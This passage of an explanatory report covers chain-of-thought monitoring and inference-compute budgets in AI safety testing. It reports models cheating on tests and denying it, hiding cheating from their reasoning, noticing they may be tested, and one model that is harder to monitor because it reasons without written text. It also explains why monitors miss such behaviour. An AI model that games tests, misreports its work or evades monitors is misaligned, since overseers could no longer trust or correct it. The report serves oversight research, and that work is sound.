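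A deployer can also let the monitor reason for longer. When OpenAI tested various monitors on GPT-5 Thinking, larger models generally did better, and so did reasoning models at higher effort. In a comparison that used o4-mini as the agent, extra effort helped more if the monitor could read the chain of thought. But extra effort doesn't let a monitor read reasoning that the model didn't write down. If the monitor reads the large model's 2,000 tokens and then writes 1,500 tokens instead of 100, at $2 per million tokens written, each check costs 0.4 cents instead of 0.12. The deployer pays this for every check, or in a cascade only for the cases that reach the strong monitor. The user waits longer only if the answer is held until the check finishes.

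The third method is to question the model after it has answered. With the prompt, reasoning and answer still in its context, the model gets a question about the property the monitor is looking for, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" The monitor then reads the new reasoning as well as the reply. OpenAI tried this with o3-mini, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 Thinking. It helped most when the original reasoning effort was low, and asking repeatedly helped further. The improvement was smaller when the monitor saw only the replies, because the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies did. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

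If the large model rereads 3,000 tokens at $1 per million and writes 1,000 more, one question costs 1.3 cents, plus 0.05 cents for the monitor. A deployer who questions the model about only 2% of requests pays less than 0.03 cents per request on average. This is by far the cheapest of the three, but it only helps if the deployer picks the right requests. A request whose reasoning looked harmless may never be selected, and the question comes too late to stop an action the agent has already taken.

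A model's replies are poor evidence of whether it cheated. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably admit this when asked. They often didn't reason about cheating in their chain of thought either.

### GPT-6 Astra

In December 2025 OpenAI also examined two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found no material loss of monitorability, though it warned that larger runs might cause one. Less than nine months later, it released a model that was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

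According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths, but the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. Monitors that could see everything, like the ones OpenAI uses in production, also did worse with Astra at most output lengths. Monitors that saw only actions and answers did better, but OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests.

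OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor than Sol mainly because it writes less reasoning. Its chains are also less informative, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. The difference in length is especially large at medium effort. In a few tests, however, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its chains were as long as Sol's, so length doesn't fully explain why it is harder to monitor.

Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. In tests that OpenAI published with the model, AISI found that Astra, with no written reasoning, had a 50% success rate on competition mathematics problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that some of the problems may have appeared in Astra's training data. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks and gives a similar estimate, probably 15 to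 40 minutes. Its researchers had previously predicted, using data up to April 2026, that models would pass seven minutes by 2028.

A monitor has no reasoning to read when a model can do a task without writing any. For tasks that do require written reasoning, OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can conceal that reasoning inside unrelated text. It concludes that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

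Nobody outside OpenAI can say with confidence why Astra needs less text. Forkast, a news site, attributes this to an architecture called recurrent depth, in which a model repeats internal steps. OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that Astra's architecture did not cause a related change, the model's greater control over its reasoning text. It is also fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure can be hard to rule out afterwards. OpenAI investigated earlier training in which graders had accidentally seen the reasoning, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found that the evidence was also compatible with serious damage to monitorability.

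OpenAI justifies the release partly because Astra misbehaves less than Sol in its alignment tests. Outside researchers have doubts about those tests. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra before release, found that the model mentioned the possibility of being tested in 41.1% of samples at xhigh effort. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rate of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction. Safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in the AI publication Transformer, suspects that OpenAI has fixed specific misbehaviours without fixing their causes. Some OpenAI staff are also worried, including Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring and says it has "no good substitute now", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors and makes no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

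Customers who build their own monitors may have even less to read. AISI had access to summaries of Astra's reasoning through the API, but up to 80% of them were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

### Control over the reasoning text

Longer reasoning is less useful to a monitor if the model can control what the text reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported on 13 models that were told how to write their reasoning, such as all in lowercase. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Larger models did somewhat better, but models did worse when they reasoned for longer.

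Length may matter partly because each additional sentence gives the model another chance to slip. If a model has an independent 98% chance of following an instruction in each sentence, it will write 20 sentences without a slip 67% of the time, but 200 sentences only 2% of the time. A single slip may be enough for a monitor to detect signs of misbehaviour.

Astra scored much higher on the same tests, following the instructions 60.9% of the time in chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found that Astra's control also weakened as its reasoning got longer. Longer reasoning therefore still seems easier to monitor, but a model that starts with more control can write for longer before it fails to follow the instructions.

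These tests are only a rough warning sign, because following a style rule differs from hiding a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared 12 models and found that those better at adding text or changing its style tended to be easier to monitor, while those better at leaving information out were often harder.

### Training for monitorability

In two papers from October 2026, researchers try to train models to write more useful reasoning. Anwar and colleagues sample several chains for each prompt and reward a chain when it makes its own answer more predictable than the other chains do. They also penalize changes in how the model turns a given chain into an answer, which discourages it from inventing a private code. This method recovered 56% of the monitorability that GPT-OSS-120B had lost on GPQA Diamond when it learned to reason briefly, while keeping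 80% of the token savings. On AIME, it recovered 24% of the lost monitorability and kept 73% of the savings.

Their experiments also separate the effect of length from that of content. They started with a small coding model that had learned to conceal its cheating. A copy trained simply to write more averaged 233 tokens of reasoning, and a monitor caught 3.9% of its cheating. Another copy, trained with their method, averaged 237 tokens, and the monitor caught 37.4%. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, their method shortened a different model's reasoning from 482 to 429 tokens. Even so, a monitor's accuracy at predicting whether the answer would be safe, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%.

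Rewarding length alone worked reasonably well only for the model that had learned to be brief. Longer chains therefore seem to help when they contain more of the reasoning behind the answer, and padding seems to add little. The coding and safety experiments used 7-billion-parameter models, and the researchers have not yet established whether the gains persist after further training or under deliberate attempts at evasion.

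Fu and colleagues teach models to describe how a hint or other change in the task affected them. They tried three methods: imitating explanations from a copy of the model that had extra guidance, reinforcement learning with other models as judges, and feedback on the model's own attempts. All three generally raised monitorability on 12 types of task. But after one of them, a small Qwen model's score on one type of task rose by 12.45 points using the upper limit for the true positive rate and fell by 6.22 using the lower limit, so it is unclear whether the monitor improved. The two scores can diverge like this when a hint causes a smaller share of the target answers than before, because that widens the gap between the limits.

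Rewarding a model for what judges think of its reasoning is also risky, since the model could learn to write reasoning that only looks open. OpenAI has committed to not directly optimizing its frontier models' chains of thought. Anwar and colleagues avoid part of the problem by training without a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

### Branches, summaries and computation without text

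Most of this evidence concerns a single chain of reasoning that a monitor can read from beginning to end. The finding about length may not apply to a search that uses its compute in other ways.

Sixty-four chains of 1,000 tokens contain as much text as one chain of 64,000 tokens, but each is short. OpenAI compared longer single chains with shorter ones, so its finding doesn't show how monitorable a set of parallel branches is. Reading all the branches might help. Suppose ten of 64 attempts use a forbidden shortcut, and each of those independently has a 70% chance of mentioning it. If the search returns one of the ten, a monitor that reads only that attempt misses the shortcut 30% of the time. A monitor that reads all 64 will almost certainly find a mention, and can then look for the shortcut in the other attempts. But if the model usually leaves the shortcut out of its reasoning, there may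 be no mention in any of them. Reading the branches also doesn't reveal why the scorer preferred one to the others.

A long-running agent may replace its older history with a summary to make room for new work. A monitor that reads only the current context then relies on the agent's account of what it did earlier. The studies of chain length don't test this situation. Anwar and colleagues tested models that write less in the first place, and they leave long agent runs to future work. AISI found that Astra's reasoning is compressed in style, with some phrases whose meaning is unclear. It also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a task. A deployer can store the full history so that the monitor can still read the older steps, but the monitor then has more to read.

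Computation that leaves no text is the hardest to monitor. AISI's tests show how much Astra can do without written reasoning, but not how often a monitor would miss misbehaviour when it works that way. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) measures monitorability in models that repeat internal computation instead of writing out every step. For tasks with an added hint, its score uses the corrected true positive rate and leaves out the true negative rate, so a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

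Redwood Research proposes that companies publish how they would recognise an architecture that makes models harder to monitor. It suggests measuring opaque serial depth, which is roughly how long a sequence of steps a model can compute without producing readable text. It also wants companies to say which features might let agents communicate in ways people can't read. In a system with high opaque serial depth or unreadable communication between agents, a larger search budget could increase the amount of reasoning without giving the monitor more of it to read.

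## Testing a model whose ability depends on the budget

Before a model is released, developers and outside testers test whether it could do harm, for example by carrying out a cyberattack. Each test limits the tokens the model can use per task, but an attacker may later give it far more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% with 50 million. A tester who stopped at 2 million could wrongly conclude that the model poses little danger.

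The token limit used to matter less because older models lost track of long tasks or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, found that this changed with models from around November 2025, which could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budget that testers usually allowed.

### How testers measure a capability curve

A capability curve plots performance against the search budget. Instead of running an agent separately at each budget, testers can give it one long run and record how many tokens it had used when it first solved the task. That run counts as a failure at every smaller budget and a success at every larger one. Suppose four runs succeed after 0.4, 3, 8 and 30 million tokens, and a fifth never succeeds. The success rate is 20% at 1 million tokens, 60% at 10 million and 80% at 50 million.

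This shortcut assumes that the agent would work the same way under a smaller limit. An agent that knew it had only 1 million tokens might skip some checks and answer sooner.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured such curves for three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5. They used Terminal-Bench 2.0, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and HealthBench (medical advice graded against criteria that doctors wrote). Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt had reached its limit, the experiment would have used about 329 billion tokens. Most attempts ended earlier because the agent solved the task or started repeating itself.

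An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts, it was told after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other half it got only an acknowledgement. Once the working history passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the older part. The researchers also used earlier AISI data from cyber tests, where agents had up to 50 million tokens for each of 71 small hacking challenges and 100 million for a simulated attack on a whole network.

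An attempt counts as a success if any of its submissions is correct, even if the agent later changes its answer. Under this rule, the success rate can never fall as the budget grows, so the curve can't show when further search makes the final answer worse. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Counting any correct submission is reasonable for cyberattacks, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. It is less reasonable for medical advice, because a patient given several answers usually can't tell which one is right.

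### What larger budgets revealed

The benefit of going beyond the usual budget varied greatly between benchmarks. The gains below are averages over the six models.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
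| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points means solving about 1.4 more problems. The two software benchmarks show small gains partly because testers already use large budgets for them. In its July 2026 post, AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on the same two benchmarks, but that comparison starts from a budget of 1 million tokens.

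On HealthBench, every model's curve flattened within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, that the judge may have stopped distinguishing good answers from better ones, or that their setup may not have suited the task.

The cyber tests gave the strongest evidence that the usual budgets were too small. About 8% of AISI's hacking tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and the latest models improved further above 100 million. No model finished the network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million.

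McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat when the last doubling of the budget raises it by less than 0.3 percentage points, which is equivalent to one point per tenfold increase. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, 0.3 points is one and a half attempts, so two late successes are enough to classify a curve as still rising. By this rule, all ten models that took the hacking tests were still improving at 50 million tokens. The rule can usefully warn that a test stopped early, but it can't show how much further a model would improve.

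AISI also converted its cyber results into time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14.

In AISI's figures, the task is seven times as long and the token budget is 20 times as large. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why inference costs rise: models take on larger tasks, and they spend more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Here, longer tasks account for a factor of seven. The remaining factor of about three comes from allowing 3.6 million tokens per hour of human work instead of 1.25 million. These figures are limits, and don't show how many tokens the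 agents used.

A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. For each task, AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a person would need, and found that token use grew as human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0. If tokens were the only constraint, a budget 20 times as large would let models complete tasks 20 to 72 times as long. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so models must also have been failing long tasks for other reasons.

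The budget also changes how fast models appear to improve. AISI had estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, based on tests with 2.5 million tokens per task. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If the same ratio applied to the older estimate, the doubling time would be 2.9 months, which would leave much less time to prepare defenses.

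Testers can't assume that a new model will follow its predecessor's curve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and by solving familiar ones more consistently. These models needed fewer tokens on only some benchmarks. AISI reports that they did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

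A single long run doesn't show what a model could do with the same tokens divided among several attempts. McFadyen and colleagues reanalysed their data to compare one attempt with the whole budget to ten attempts with a tenth of it each. The ten attempts counted as a success if any one succeeded.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
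| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |

On HealthBench, more attempts improved results, but longer attempts hardly helped. An answer counted as a success here if it scored above the median, which is a low standard. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget across attempts helped only above 23 million tokens, because smaller shares ran out before the agent got far enough. The newest models gained least from splitting, and on FrontierMath GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long attempt.

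Safety results for a model's standard mode don't automatically carry over to OpenAI's pro and ultra modes or to Google's Deep Think. OpenAI's curve across effort levels for GPT-5.6 helps show the effect of longer reasoning, but the table suggests that parallel attempts could add anywhere from two to 28 points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the table assumes that a product always picks a correct answer from its attempts. The safest approach is to test each mode as customers will use it.

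On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised success by 25.2 points when the agent was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where users can already check answers, for example by running code or verifying formal proofs.

### What a full test costs

One agent evaluation has 107 tasks, each run five times with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. That makes 535 runs and up to 26.75 billion tokens.

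AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with this limit, and never more than $60. At those prices, the 535 runs needed to test one model at one effort level in one area of risk would cost about $5,350, and at most $32,100. Each effort level needs its own runs, so testing five levels could take 134 billion tokens and cost about $27,000.

Even tests with smaller budgets become expensive when there are many runs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. That is under $2 per run, less than a fifth of AISI's average.

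Token use grows fastest on hard tasks. In AISI's results, success rates rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. In its example of a model that goes from 5% to 30%, each doubling adds 5.4 percentage points. If the trend continued, reaching 50% would take about 660 million tokens per run, and the 535 runs could use 350 billion tokens in total.

To help choose budgets, Irregular proposes using cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as more money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests that finding the budget where it is lowest can help testers avoid overspending.

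But the budget with the lowest cost per success can be a poor place to stop a safety test. Suppose 100 attempts at $2 each produce 20 successes, for $10 per success, while 100 attempts at $10 each produce 40, for $25 per success. The smaller budget costs less per success but produces half as many. An attacker who expects to steal thousands of dollars would pay the extra $15 per success.

Testers can save money by running fewer repetitions. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that tracks the uncertainty in a result as runs finish. It stops testing when the estimate is precise enough or when more data no longer changes the uncertainty. Otherwise, the test runs to its planned end.

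*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch) tested the tool on an evaluation with 200 tasks, each run ten times. Across nine settings, the tool removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs, and the overall conclusions were equivalent. Removing 97% leaves only 60 of the 2,000 runs, so at least 140 tasks were never tried. This is fine for estimating an average, but a safety tester may be looking for the one dangerous task that the model can do, and could miss it.

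Rare successes, like rare defects, are easy to miss. With a success rate of 0.5%, 60 runs would produce no successes 74% of the time, so the tool requires more data when the estimated rate is below 1%.

AISI tested optstop on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, where each run is short. AISI warns that the savings may be smaller for evaluations with fewer repetitions. The tool also doesn't shorten individual runs, so removing 57% of the 535 agent runs would still leave 230, which could use up to 11.5 billion tokens.

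### Forecasting from shorter runs

Predicting the result of a long run from a short one would save more. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues try to make this prediction separately for each task in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*.

They start from the pattern AISI had seen, in which average success rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the token budget. Successful runs on the same task, however, tend to need a similar number of tokens, so the chance of solving it climbs steeply over a fairly narrow range of budgets. Suppose the climbs for 20 tasks are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 100,000 and 10 million tokens. Going from 100,000 to 1 million then adds about ten solved tasks, and going from 1 million to 10 million adds ten more, so average success rises steadily even though success on each task does not.

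The budget needed to succeed varies much more with repeated independent attempts than with a serial run. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a tenth of searches succeed on the first attempt, while 12% need more than 20. Jorgensen and colleagues model a serial run as a random walk that drifts towards its goal, which gives each task an S-shaped curve.

With such a model, a run that stops early still provides information. If an agent hasn't solved a task after 1 million tokens, we learn only that a solution would take more than 1 million, if the agent would ever find one, so we don't count the run as a failure. Let *F*(*t*) be the modelled probability of success within *t* tokens, and *f*(*t*) its density. In a standard analysis of such data, a run that succeeds after *t* tokens contributes *f*(*t*) to the likelihood, and a run that stops unsolved at 1 million tokens contributes 1 −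 *F*(1 million). Fitting the model means finding curves that make all the observed runs likely.

Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs with a limit of 1 million tokens each were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. Those runs use at most 20 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 26.75 billion that the full evaluation may need.

Distinguishing two models is easier than predicting what either will do at 50 million tokens. Suppose an agent would solve one task after 5 million tokens but could never solve another. Runs of 1 million tokens fail on both, and 1 − *F*(1 million) is close to 1 for both. Jorgensen and colleagues report that the new tasks each model can solve are hard to predict, and these are often what a safety tester most needs to know about. They conclude that evaluators will have to keep increasing their budgets.

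Short runs could still help testers decide which models to examine first. A model that clearly beats its predecessor within 1 million tokens is a good candidate for the large-budget test. AISI is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each evaluation by checking whether models keep solving harder tasks as the budget grows.

### Budgets in safety frameworks

Several developers have safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards. A threshold in these frameworks is ambiguous unless it specifies a search budget. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards when a model succeeds on 20% of a set of cyber tasks. If AISI's example model improves evenly with each doubling of the budget, it scores 17.5% with 10 million tokens and passes 20% at about 14 million. Two testers with the same model, tasks and threshold could reach opposite conclusions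 if they used different budgets.

In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown argues that single scores hide trends in both ability and safety. He wants evaluators to plot performance against compute and developers to update their frameworks to account for "realistic high-compute use". McFadyen and colleagues make a similar case and add that testers should compare generations of models at equal budgets, across a wide range.

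A realistic compute budget for a test is hard to determine. A larger budget might always reveal something new, but using more compute than any attacker would is wasteful. The right budget depends on whose abilities the test is meant to measure. Results at small budgets show what almost anyone could do with the model, while results at large budgets show what a well-funded group could do.

Token prices also fall. If $10 buys 50 million tokens at release and the price halves twice, the same $10 buys 200 million. In AISI's example, this would raise the success rate from 30% to about 41% without any change to the model. A developer could therefore state the largest budget it tested, project the success rate at several times that budget, and repeat the test when prices drop.

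Such a projection can be wrong in either direction. The curve may flatten, as on HealthBench, or a longer run may solve tasks on which shorter runs showed no sign of progress. A projection that crosses a danger threshold is a good reason to run the longer test, but one that stays below it is weak evidence of safety.

### Searching further than in training

Some models keep improving at budgets far larger than any they commonly used in training. James Tillman calls this compute extrapolation in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026). Suppose a model learned to reason with at most 100,000 tokens per task. It extrapolates if its answers keep improving at 1 million or 1 billion tokens when people use it, but not if they stop improving at about 100,000.

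Tillman defines *N* as the compute per task such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used *N* or less. A model shows compute extrapolation if its performance still improves when it uses more than *N* on a task. The definition uses the 99th percentile instead of the maximum so that one unusually long training task doesn't change the result.

Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of *N* at which improvement stops. The slope is the gain beyond *N* divided by the gain the earlier trend predicts. Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of tasks at *N*, after gaining 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute. The trend predicts 50% at 10*N*. If the model reaches 46%, it has gained 6 of the 10 predicted points, so the slope is 0.6.

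Outsiders can hardly measure either number, because developers don't publish how much compute each training task used. If a model's performance rises as its budget grows from 1 million to 50 million tokens, the model may be extrapolating well beyond short training tasks, or just using what it learned on tasks of 100 million tokens. AISI's finding that newer models use larger budgets well is compatible with both explanations.

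If a model can't extrapolate, *N* is a natural point for the developer to stop testing, since longer runs won't reveal much more. If it can, testing has no natural limit, and the model may have abilities that nobody saw during training. Tillman believes that developers began to master compute extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains, and that better memory management and larger teams of agents will extend it.

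### Thresholds based on training compute

Some laws single out models for extra scrutiny based on how much computation was used to train them. The EU's AI Act (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. California's SB 53 (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup>. Training computation is fixed before the model receives a request, so these thresholds don't measure how much the model searches when it answers one.

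Toby Ord raised this problem in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. If a developer can use search in place of training, a model below the threshold might perform like one above it.

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) estimates how much extra inference compute makes up for less training compute. The post examines thresholds that a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed for an international agreement, including a ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla finds that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 10<sup>1.4</sup>, or 25, times as much compute at inference, which is within an earlier estimate of 10 to 100.

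The post's own figures imply a smaller increase in inference. To match the GPQA Diamond score of models with ten times the training compute, smaller models needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, a factor of 14, or 10<sup>1.16</sup>. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, a common rule of thumb, each token from the smaller model also takes only about a third as much computation, so total computation rises by a factor of between four and five. These estimates are rough because they come from one score on one benchmark.

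Even a 25-fold higher cost may not deter someone who needs only a few answers. Suppose a task costs $10 with the larger model and $250 with the smaller one. Using the smaller model for a million such tasks would cost a company an extra $240 million, which could pay for a lot of training, but an attacker with ten tasks would spend only $2,400 more.

Ruiloba Portilla still thinks thresholds are useful, because models with more training compute scored higher at every inference budget and extra tokens eventually stopped helping. How well the substitution worked also depended on the model and the task. Of two open models that OpenAI released together, the larger gained about five times as much per extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller gained more on tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

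The finding that returns run out is less convincing for long agent tasks. It comes largely from question-and-answer benchmarks, while AISI's hacking curves were still rising at 50 million tokens. Developers can also use search to produce high-quality training examples for the next model. Ruiloba Portilla finds that this is becoming much cheaper but has no direct evidence of how far developers rely on it.

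Measuring training compute already fails to identify some leading models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released this year had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. One reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

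Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested basing limits on pretraining loss, among other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but warns that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The loss is also the same whether a caller gives the model a search budget of a thousand tokens or a billion, so a limit based on it would still need a capability curve.
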